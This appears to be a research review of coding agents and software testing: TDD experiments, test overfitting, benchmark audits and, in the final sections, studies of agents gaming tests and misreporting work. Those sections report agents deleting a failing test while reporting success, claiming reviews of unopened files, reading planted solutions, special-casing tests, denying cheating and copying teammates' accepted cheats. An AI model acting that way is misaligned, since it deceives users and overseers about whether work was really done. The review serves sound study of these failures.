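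For example, a test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of four wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875, which would have earned a reward of 0.5. Only a test that classified every patch correctly could earn the full reward of 1. Checking tests against wrong patches matters because a test can pass on the correct solution and still accept many wrong ones.

After this stage, the model wrote a genuine fail-to-pass test for 62.2% of tasks. With these tests, the original repair agent solved 64.1% of tasks, so the feedback now helped, whereas before it had done harm. The repair model and harness were the same in both cases, so this is strong evidence that the quality of the tests made the difference.

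Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, which raised its score without tests to 68.3%. Tests from the trained test writer raised the score further to 72.6%, while tests from the untrained one lowered it from 68.3% to 64.6%. The complete system scored 11.4 points higher than the original agent, but about 7 of those points came from better repairs before any test feedback. It also used more computing power, because it had to write tests and revise patches.

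In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, the agent's first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so an empty list skipped the check. A separate test agent, which hadn't seen the patch, had written a test that used an empty list. The test failed, and the repair agent corrected the condition. An agent that had overlooked empty lists in its patch might well have left them out of its tests too.

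The trained test writer may not work equally well in every programming language. It was trained only on Python, and it wrote a fail-to-pass test for 66.7% of Rust tasks, 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

### Small steps and detailed instructions

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest gains from a test-driven process. Their system, TDDev, created 20 web applications from written descriptions. TDDev opens each application in a browser, where a tester model clicks buttons and fills in forms. If something doesn't work, the tester describes what it did and what went wrong, and the coding agent uses this to fix the problem.

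The researchers compared three ways of organising this work. In the first, the agent builds and tests a single feature at a time, rerunning the earlier tests after each change. In the second, it builds the whole application before testing and repairing it. In the third, the agent decides when to test and when to stop. The baseline agent could read the tests but had no TDDev tools for running them. Scores are the percentage of tests passed, with half credit for a partial pass.

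| Coding model and agent | Baseline | One feature at a time | Whole application | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simple agent | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax-M3, simple agent | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenCode | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, simple agent | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with Sonnet 4.6 as tester | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

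All the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were statistically significant, but none of the changes for Qwen3.5-397B were significant when it also acted as the tester.

The table gives some support for working in small steps. Working on one feature at a time beat working on the whole application in every row, by 0.4 to 9.2 points. Repairs to the whole application often changed shared code, such as navigation or filters, and broke features that had worked. With MiniMax-M3 and the simple agent, the score fell between attempts in 14 of the 20 applications. But Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between the three methods were statistically significant, and Sonnet 4.6 did best when it organised the work itself.

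Small steps also use more tokens. For each application, Sonnet 4.6 used about 4.3 million extra tokens when it worked on one feature at a time and 1.5 million extra when it worked on the whole application. In Böckeler's experiment, TDD runs used between 3 and 8.5 times as many tokens as the others. The difference in price would be smaller, because many of these tokens were text that the model had already read, which providers usually charge less for.

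People wrote the tests for this comparison, so TDDev's results don't show that agents benefit from writing their own. The final scores came from the same tests, which the agents had been able to practise on. Sonnet 4.6 was also the final judge in every case, which may have favoured the runs where it had been the tester. But MiniMax-M3 gained about as much when it did its own testing, so any such bias can't explain the overall result.

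TDDev can also write its own tests. In a separate trial, Sonnet 4.6 wrote them for 101 applications. These tests covered 88.9% of the requirements in the human-written tests, but often missed details that the descriptions didn't state explicitly, such as confirmation messages. An agent's own tests might therefore guide it fairly well, but the main experiment didn't use them.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) found that instructing an agent to follow TDD can backfire. They tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model run on consumer hardware, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They gave one version of the agent an ordinary prompt, another instructions to follow TDD, and a third both TDD instructions and a map of the existing tests that a change might affect. The map links tests to code through file names, function calls and imports. The agent looks up the files it has changed, runs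 the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues think the TDD instructions took up space that the small model needed for the code and encouraged it to attempt larger changes. They argue that telling an agent which tests to run helps more than describing a procedure.

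A few patches account for most of the increase from 6.08% to 9.94%, which makes it less convincing. Under the TDD instructions, five patches broke every regression test for their tasks, and four of them caused 683 of the 799 failures. Without those four patches, the rate would be about 1.6%. With the ordinary prompt, two patches caused 402 of the 562 failures, and the rate without them would be about 1.8%. The agent with the map submitted no patch for the four tasks behind those 683 failures, which helped keep its rate low.

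Five patches broke every test under the TDD instructions, compared with three under the ordinary prompt. These are serious failures, but there are too few to show that the TDD instructions caused them. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they caution that larger models may respond differently. It is still sensible to run the relevant existing tests, because they come from people who knew how the software should behave, and running them doesn't depend on how the agent interprets the new request.

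### Why the results disagree

Differences in test quality explain much of the disagreement. The strongest evidence comes from ExecCritic and TDDev, because both changed the source of the feedback while keeping the same coding model. In ExecCritic, better tests turned a loss into a gain. In TDDev, Qwen3.5-397B improved under all three methods when Sonnet 4.6 became the tester, although the gain was clearly significant only under the method that let the agent decide.

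In the TDDev runs, Qwen3.5-397B marked 56.2% of tests as failed when it tested its own applications, compared with 21.3% when Sonnet 4.6 did the testing. Qwen often made mistakes while using the browser and reported them as application failures. The coding agent wasted its repair attempts on these false reports, and the system gave up on 48.8% of features, compared with 12.1% when Sonnet 4.6 was the tester.

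Model strength matters too, but a model that writes good code doesn't always write good tests. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest baseline score of the three models in TDDev, yet it was the only one that didn't clearly benefit from its own testing. The much smaller Qwen-3.5-35B became a useful test writer through training.

The type of task may explain why Sonnet 4.6 gained 15 to 24 points in TDDev but showed no clear benefit from TDD in Böckeler's experiment. A web application can look correct in its source files and still fail when someone clicks a button. TDDev's browser tests exposed such failures, which the agent's ordinary tools didn't easily reveal. In Böckeler's experiment, the agent could run its small programs directly and see what they returned. Agents could also run the code directly in the bug-fixing tasks that Chen and colleagues studied, where writing more test files made little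 difference.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in who wrote the tests and how the researchers measured success. ExecCritic found that GPT-5.6's own tests helped much less on the broader tasks of SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that the breadth of the task also matters.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of writing tests before the code. A direct comparison would have half the agents write tests first and half write them afterwards, with the same model, the same tasks, and the same opportunity to run tests and repair code. Böckeler's experiment comes closest, but it is small, and its TDD runs differed from the others in more than when the tests were written. She has since stopped telling her coding agents to write tests first. She instead uses mutation testing to find weak tests, which works equally well on tests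 written before or after the code.

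## Why code that passes its tests can still be wrong

A patch is called plausible if it passes its tests, but it is correct only if it also does what the software should do on every other input it may receive. A claim that a patch passes therefore means little unless the reader knows which tests were run. A correct patch doesn't have to match the developers' own fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches used different code from the developers' fixes.

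Wrong code can pass when the tests omit some behaviour, check for the wrong result, or are based on the same misreading of the request as the patch. It can also pass when the harness reports the results incorrectly. Any of this can happen without the agent trying to game the tests.

### How a wrong patch gets through

The most familiar cause is behaviour that the tests don't check. In one SWE-bench Verified task, agents had to make Django pass a database password to the PostgreSQL command-line client through an environment variable, which can hold only text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 agent-written patches didn't convert the password to text. They passed because the official test used the password `secret`, but they would crash on a password stored as the number 12345.

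A test with a wrong expected result accepts faulty code and rejects correct code. A repair tool can easily produce such tests when it copies expected results from the program it is supposed to repair. Wu and colleagues describe an older repair tool, UnsatGuided, that added tests generated this way. The tests reduced damage to existing behaviour in 16 of 19 cases, but they helped with incomplete fixes in only two cases and made them worse in two others.

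Expected results can also go out of date when the requirements change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour, because no failure drew attention to them.

A misreading of the specification is harder to find by adding tests when the tests share it. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that had to support default values in both unnamed functions, such as `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. Its code handled only unnamed functions, and every test it wrote covered only those. The code failed both hidden test suites. After further training, the model started from the named example in the specification and looked for variants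 that might prove its interpretation wrong.

Even good tests help little if the harness records their results incorrectly. Wu and colleagues cite UTBoost, a project that corrected the program SWE-bench used to read its test logs. The correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified and 64 in a smaller, overlapping subset. Teams can reduce this risk by recording every test that ran and its result, because a skipped test may otherwise look the same as one that passed.

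### The Django JSONField case

Django's admin site lets staff view and edit database records in a browser. According to a bug report, the site displayed read-only JSON values in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) shows how an automated system tried to fix this.

The system generated a test from the report, using the same example. Its first patch failed, so a model revised the code until the test passed. This is the core of the revised patch:

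```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

The function `json.dumps` turns a Python value into JSON text. If the conversion fails, the patch returns the placeholder that the admin site displays for an empty field. The hidden test checked four other values:

| Stored value | Expected display | Result of the revised patch |
|---|---|---|
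| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | correct |
| `['a', 'b']` | `["a", "b"]` | correct |
| `'a'` | `"a"` | correct |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | empty-field placeholder |

The last value uses a pair as a key, which JSON doesn't allow. The hidden test checks that the site falls back on Python's notation, but the patch makes the field look empty. Few users would encounter this case, because a field meant for JSON should rarely hold such a value, but those who did would see no data and no error message. The generated test could not catch the problem because its one example converts to JSON without an error, so the faulty last line never ran.

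### Overfitting to generated tests

Test overfitting occurs when code passes the tests an agent saw but fails hidden tests or breaks other behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues measured it on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, one tool used the model to write a patch, and another used the same model to write a test from the bug report and the old code.

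| Outcome | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden evaluation | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| More patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden evaluation | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Failures among all passing patches | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

The revision loop started only when the first patch failed the generated test. A model acting as critic read the test, the changed functions and the output, then chose whether to revise the code or the test. The loop ended as soon as the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code, or after 15 rounds. Until then, a reward decided whether each revised pair of patch and test replaced the previous one:

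*reward* = 1/3 × *F* + 1/3 × *P* + 1/3 × *C*

*F* is 1 if the test fails on the old code and 0 otherwise. *P* is 1 if the test passes on the new code and 0 otherwise. *C* is the share of the patch's added or deleted lines that the test runs. Suppose a test fails on both versions and runs six of ten changed lines. The reward is 1/3 + 0 + 0.2, or about 0.53. If the next revision of the test still fails on both versions but runs nine of the ten lines, the reward rises to about 0.63 and the loop keeps the revision.

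This formula does not measure whether the test's expected result is right. A wrong patch and a wrong test can earn the full reward if they agree and the test runs every changed line. The loop also rarely corrected the test. In 18 of Claude's 22 successful revisions, only the code changed.

The loop revised patches only on tasks where the first patch and the test had disagreed. These tasks were probably harder, so the failure rate of over 60% after revision doesn't mean that revision broke good patches at that rate. Eight of Claude's 22 revised patches passed the hidden evaluation. One of those eight tasks had already had a correct patch, and revision broke correct patches for two other tasks, so the net gain was five tasks. The loop therefore helped a little, but passing the test only after revision was much weaker evidence of a correct patch than passing it with the first patch.

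Hiding the generated test from the model and telling it only whether the patch had passed did not solve the problem. With Claude, 13 of the 18 revised patches that passed the generated test still failed the hidden evaluation. When the researchers also removed the extra debugging information, eight of the 14 that passed failed the evaluation. These samples are too small to rank the three set-ups, but neither set-up that hid the test produced more correct patches than showing it.

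When Ahmed and colleagues also let the loop use the benchmark's true tests, Claude solved only 14 more tasks, for a total of 243. This gain is uncertain, because the paper's table for the same experiment lists 210 solved tasks. Among patches that passed the true tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke a regression test. Newer agents seem to make better use of good tests, as GPT-5.6 did in ExecCritic.

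The study did not establish whether the patch or the generated test was at fault in each case. Some failures may also reflect flaws in the hidden tests. The exact rates therefore apply to these two models and this set-up.

Newer models can overfit too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents tried to improve other AI agents and measured their progress on a set of visible cases. The versions they chose gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on held-back cases from the same pool. In 14 of 25 runs, the coding agents had fitted their work to specific visible cases. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched keywords in each task to instructions for the kinds of task it had seen. Its score rose by 59.4 points on visible cases and fell by 15.1 on held-back ones.

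A lower score on hidden cases doesn't always mean overfitting, because those cases may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026) checks for this on a building-design task by comparing agents' designs with the best designs known. The agents' scores fell by 0.107 reward points more from visible to hidden cases than the best designs' scores did, but about half of that difference was linked to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. In five of the seven tasks where visible scores were the worst guide to hidden ones, the main failure was simply that the agent had never run a test on cases like the hidden ones.

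### How stronger tests change benchmark scores

If official benchmark tests also miss faults, published scores count some wrong patches as correct. To find out how many, Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. All had passed the benchmark's tests.

GPT-5 wrote stricter tests. It first added tests for code related to the official fix that the existing tests never ran. Next, it wrote deliberately faulty versions of the fix that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on SWE-Bench Verified. A harder benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily have stricter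 tests.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. The JSONField patch followed a similar pattern.

However, GPT-5 had access to the official fix when it wrote the tests, so some tests might have rejected patches just for working differently from that fix. The researchers checked all 500 tasks, found such tests in 53 of them, and corrected those tests before calculating the results above. When they excluded the 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. This is a safer estimate, but it still depends on the researchers having found every unfair test.

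PatchDiff, another audit that Wu and colleagues discuss, examined 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, taken from three systems. Running all the tests available in the projects exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. Generated tests also revealed 260 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. The proportion of wrong patches is hard to determine because the issue often doesn't specify what the program should do.

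### What project maintainers would accept

A patch can also pass its tests and still be unfit to merge. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The study extended an earlier comparison in which METR itself had reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

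Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even with this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The average model scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

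Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, and others for code quality problems, such as not following the project's standards. The result therefore doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as human contributors normally would. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents might do better.

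### Tests in real pull requests, and what coverage leaves out

In everyday development, agents often submit code without tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, only 49.6% also changed tests.

In merged pull requests, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any of the changed lines, so passing those tests was no evidence that the new code worked.

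In merged pull requests that changed both code and tests, agents' own tests raised coverage from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python. Most of these pull requests, however, showed no gain. Many of the Java ones already had full coverage, while in Python, agents often added tests that ran code other than the lines they had changed.

Tests covered error handling especially poorly. They missed 81.0% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors, which is where the JSONField patch went wrong. For Java, they missed 86.0%, but of only 43 lines. All the coverage results come from projects the researchers could build and run, so they may not represent other projects.

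Agents look better when compared with human developers. Milanese and colleagues analysed 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and for changes of similar size, the odds that a pull request included test changes were 1.65 times as high when an agent had taken part. Agents added new tests more often, but changed or deleted old ones less often. In the 95 projects the researchers could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests ran.

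Agent-written and human-written tests also look broadly similar. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared individual tests from TypeScript projects. The median agent-written test had 12 lines and two assertions, while the median human-written one had 11 lines and one assertion. Agents' tests tended to have simpler logic. More assertions may mean more thorough checks, but the study did not measure how many faults the tests could detect.

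Test coverage records only whether a line ran, so it does not show whether the tests would catch a fault in that line. It would have been a useful warning for the JSONField patch, whose faulty line never ran. For the Django password patches, it would have given false reassurance, because the test ran the faulty line with a password that happened to work.

The experiments with stronger SWE-bench tests show the same limit. GPT-5's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code that had not run raised this number only to 198, while adding tests against deliberately faulty patches raised it to 251.

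*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports coverage and mutation score for the same sets of tests:

| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 90.5% | 75.2% |
| Cursor | 87.5% | 64.7% |
| Codex | 75.5% | 54.6% |
| People | 73.0% | 56.6% |

Claude's tests ran about nine-tenths of the code but missed a quarter of the planted faults. Codex's tests ran slightly more of the code than the human tests did but caught a slightly smaller share of the planted faults. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026), whose measures included two kinds of mutation testing, also found Claude's tests broadly comparable to human tests. Agents can therefore write tests about as well as people do, but human tests often miss a lot too.

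Agents do less well when they have to write a complete set of tests from a specification alone. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave them this task for 165 applications, each with an average of 74 faulty versions that each broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5 did best. On the correct program, 96.1% of its tests passed, but together they caught only 55.5% of the faults. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%. Yet programs that the two models wrote from the same specifications passed more than 90% of the reference tests.

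In one application, the `run` command had to accept several file paths, but a faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one path, so the faulty version passed. Claude Opus 5's test supplied two and caught the fault. Most faults in this benchmark were similarly narrow, and 73% were each caught by only one reference test, so a set of tests had to be very thorough to score well. The reference tests catch every fault by design, so the scores don't show how agents compare with people.

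A test that already passes on the unfixed code cannot show that a fix worked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes by coding agents for slow software. In 17 of 28 merged fixes with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code. Nearly half of the merged fixes also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests did not cover.

### When stricter tests reject good code

Running more tests on a fixed set of patches can lower the number that pass but can't raise it. The added tests reject only bad patches if the results they expect follow from the request. Otherwise they may also reject correct ones.

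OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular solution. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One such task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests because of the other two.

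These rates probably overstate the problem for the benchmark as a whole, because OpenAI chose tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one. That sample is small, but it suggests wrongful rejection is less common on ordinary tasks.

A filter can also discard so many correct patches that the results are worse than with no filter. Wu and colleagues describe PATCH-SIM, an older filter that compares how a program runs before and after a repair. In its original evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. When later researchers applied it to ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools, the number of cases in which the first patch was correct fell from 176 to 127.

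Generated tests can accept wrong patches and reject correct ones. In an experiment on SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce bugs, 47.8% of the patches that passed the generated tests were correct, but the tests rejected four-fifths of the correct patches. A team that judges such tests only by the wrong patches they catch would overlook the correct ones they reject.

### What to record before calling a patch verified

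Wu and colleagues propose a five-part evidence profile for any claim that a patch is correct. The example below applies it to the `parse_price` function from the section on test loops, assuming the agent wrote the new test itself.

| Part of the profile | What to record | Example: the `parse_price` patch |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote each test, when, and what the agent could see | The agent wrote the German-price test and saw every result; no tests stayed hidden |
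| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests check | One plain price and one German price; no American prices |
| Oracle basis and dependence | Where the expected results came from, and whether the patch relies on the same source | The agent's reading of the request determined both the test and the code |
| Execution integrity | Which software versions and tests ran, with any skips, errors, timeouts and reruns | Both tests ran and passed; the team still needs to save the log and software versions |
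| Label adjudication | Who judged the patch against the requirements, by what rule, and what remains uncertain | Nobody has decided what should happen to `1,250.00` |

The rows of the profile should not be combined into a single score, because a strong entry in one does not make up for a weak entry in another. For example, an expert's judgement can't make up for a test that never ran. The team should also record how many patches the agent tried and how it chose the final one, because repeated attempts give a wrong patch more chances to pass the tests.

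The oracle needs particular care in everyday work, where a team has no official fix to compare against and has to use a written requirement, a supplier's price list, a maintainer's decision or something similar. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether keeping these records leads to better decisions, but the `parse_price` example shows how they can expose a gap. Both tests pass, so the patch is plausible. Before calling it verified, the team would need to decide how the function should treat American prices, and test that behaviour.

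## When an agent games the tests or misreports the result

The faulty JSONField patch passed its generated test but mishandled a case the model hadn't seen. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to get around the test, and test overfitting like this can happen without any such intent. Test gaming means making the tests pass in a way that defeats their purpose. An agent might remove a failing test, weaken it until it accepts the wrong result, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. An agent can also misreport its work, for example by claiming an approval that nobody gave.

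An agent can edit a test without gaming it. If an online shop raised its minimum order for free shipping from 50 to 60 euros, a test that expects free shipping at 50 would have to change. The edit is legitimate if the new test still fails on code that gets the new rule wrong.

Overfitted and gamed patches can look alike in testing because both pass the visible tests and may fail hidden ones. They need different remedies because adding tests helps against overfitting, but an agent that removes tests can remove the new ones too.

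### Why training can reward gaming

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning, which favours high-scoring attempts. ExecCritic's test writer was also trained this way. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, a shortcut that passes them earns the same reward as a real fix. Exploiting a scoring rule without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

Hard tasks make the problem worse because fewer honest attempts pass. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 2% of its attempts and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, all 20 shortcuts and 49 of the 980 honest attempts pass, so shortcuts make up 29% of the rewarded attempts. On an easy task, where 90% of honest attempts pass, they would make up only about 2%.

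Training can also reward misreporting if a grader reads the agent's summary without checking it. The habit may spread beyond the training tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes research Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

### Rates in real coding sessions

The best field data come from Transluce, an AI research organisation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang used a judge model to check each transcript for overselling, where the agent gives the user a misleadingly good account of its work, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a check on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if the conduct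 was blatant or had serious consequences.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Transluce | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour describes only the public sessions, and the rate across both sets is closer to 1%. The difference between the sets could come from the users, the models or the tasks, and one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases. But many sessions had no review step to evade, so the monitor-evasion rate must be higher among sessions that had one. Monitor evasion also includes behaviour other than test gaming, such as merging code without authorisation.

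In one session, the user asked the agent to update integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report to the user it listed "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick. It also reported 16 converted tests in the file that had lost one, so a user who read only the report had no reason to look for a missing test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* that agents also claim to have reviewed files they never opened.

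Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly, and a model classified 45 of them as test tampering. Users do notice tampering, but we can't calculate from these reports how often it happens, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor check. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from testing five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. A Chinese news report on the same study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives cheating rates between 7.8% and 14.1% and adds that reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either. The tasks were hacking exercises, so the rates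 don't carry over to ordinary programming, but agents might be just as reluctant to admit cheating there.

### Planted shortcuts and the effect of instructions

Field studies depend on a judge noticing misconduct. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided this by planting files that an agent could use to cheat and recording any access to them with monitoring software. They took 89 programming and command-line tasks and added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests used to grade the agent's work. Each of five agents attempted every task under five conditions, from no extra instruction to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent used the planted files.

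| Model | No instruction | General warning | Warning about a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

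For four of the five models, a general warning against unintended solutions roughly halved the rate, and more specific instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose under the general warning. With fewer than 90 runs per condition, the rise could be chance, but the warning clearly didn't help as it did with the other models. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic condition, because a developer can tell an agent not to cheat but doesn't know which vulnerabilities to warn it about.

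The first column needs careful reading because some agents may have treated the reference solutions and test files as ordinary project files. The folder's README described what they were but didn't forbid anyone to open them. In one run without instructions, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark counts this as a hack, and the result doesn't show that the model could solve the task alone, but the user knew what had happened. Other cases are harder to excuse. In one, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution after a warning about an information leak, on the grounds that it needed only the method and not the answer.

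The rates are also lower bounds, because the monitoring covered only the planted files. Agents used these files more often on harder tasks. The training arithmetic above would lead us to expect this, but a struggling agent also has more reason to search for help. In the runs with the general warning, half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run, so a limit on repair attempts would fail to prevent much of the hacking.

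A second experiment found that instructions had a similar limit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and the penalty of automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Cheating increased in four models, though some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt. Some of the remaining cheating shifted to a different method, so banning known shortcuts can leave others open.

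How often a model games tests varies by benchmark. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by special-casing them, the models special-cased the tests on 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, they cheated on at most 2% of tasks. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three models but gamed ImpossibleBench the least.

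### The newest models

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public set of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) had the lowest rates. Faisal reports that the seven best models all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and is also the source for the figures below on models outside Google and OpenAI.

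| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%. The drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is encouraging because it compares two models from the same developer on the same test. But the estimate for Opus 5.5 is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also covers more than test gaming. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The ranking is therefore only a rough guide to whether an agent will weaken a team's tests. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

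OpenAI's own data point the same way. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI credits changes throughout training, including changes to how it grades the model during reinforcement learning. It cautions in its system card that models can sometimes recognise a test, which limits what such results show about ordinary use, where a model may behave differently.

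### Do agents copy an accepted shortcut?

Coding agents increasingly work in teams or on code that other agents wrote, so one agent's shortcut could become an example for the next. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents drawn from six frontier models. The agents received programming tasks and a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

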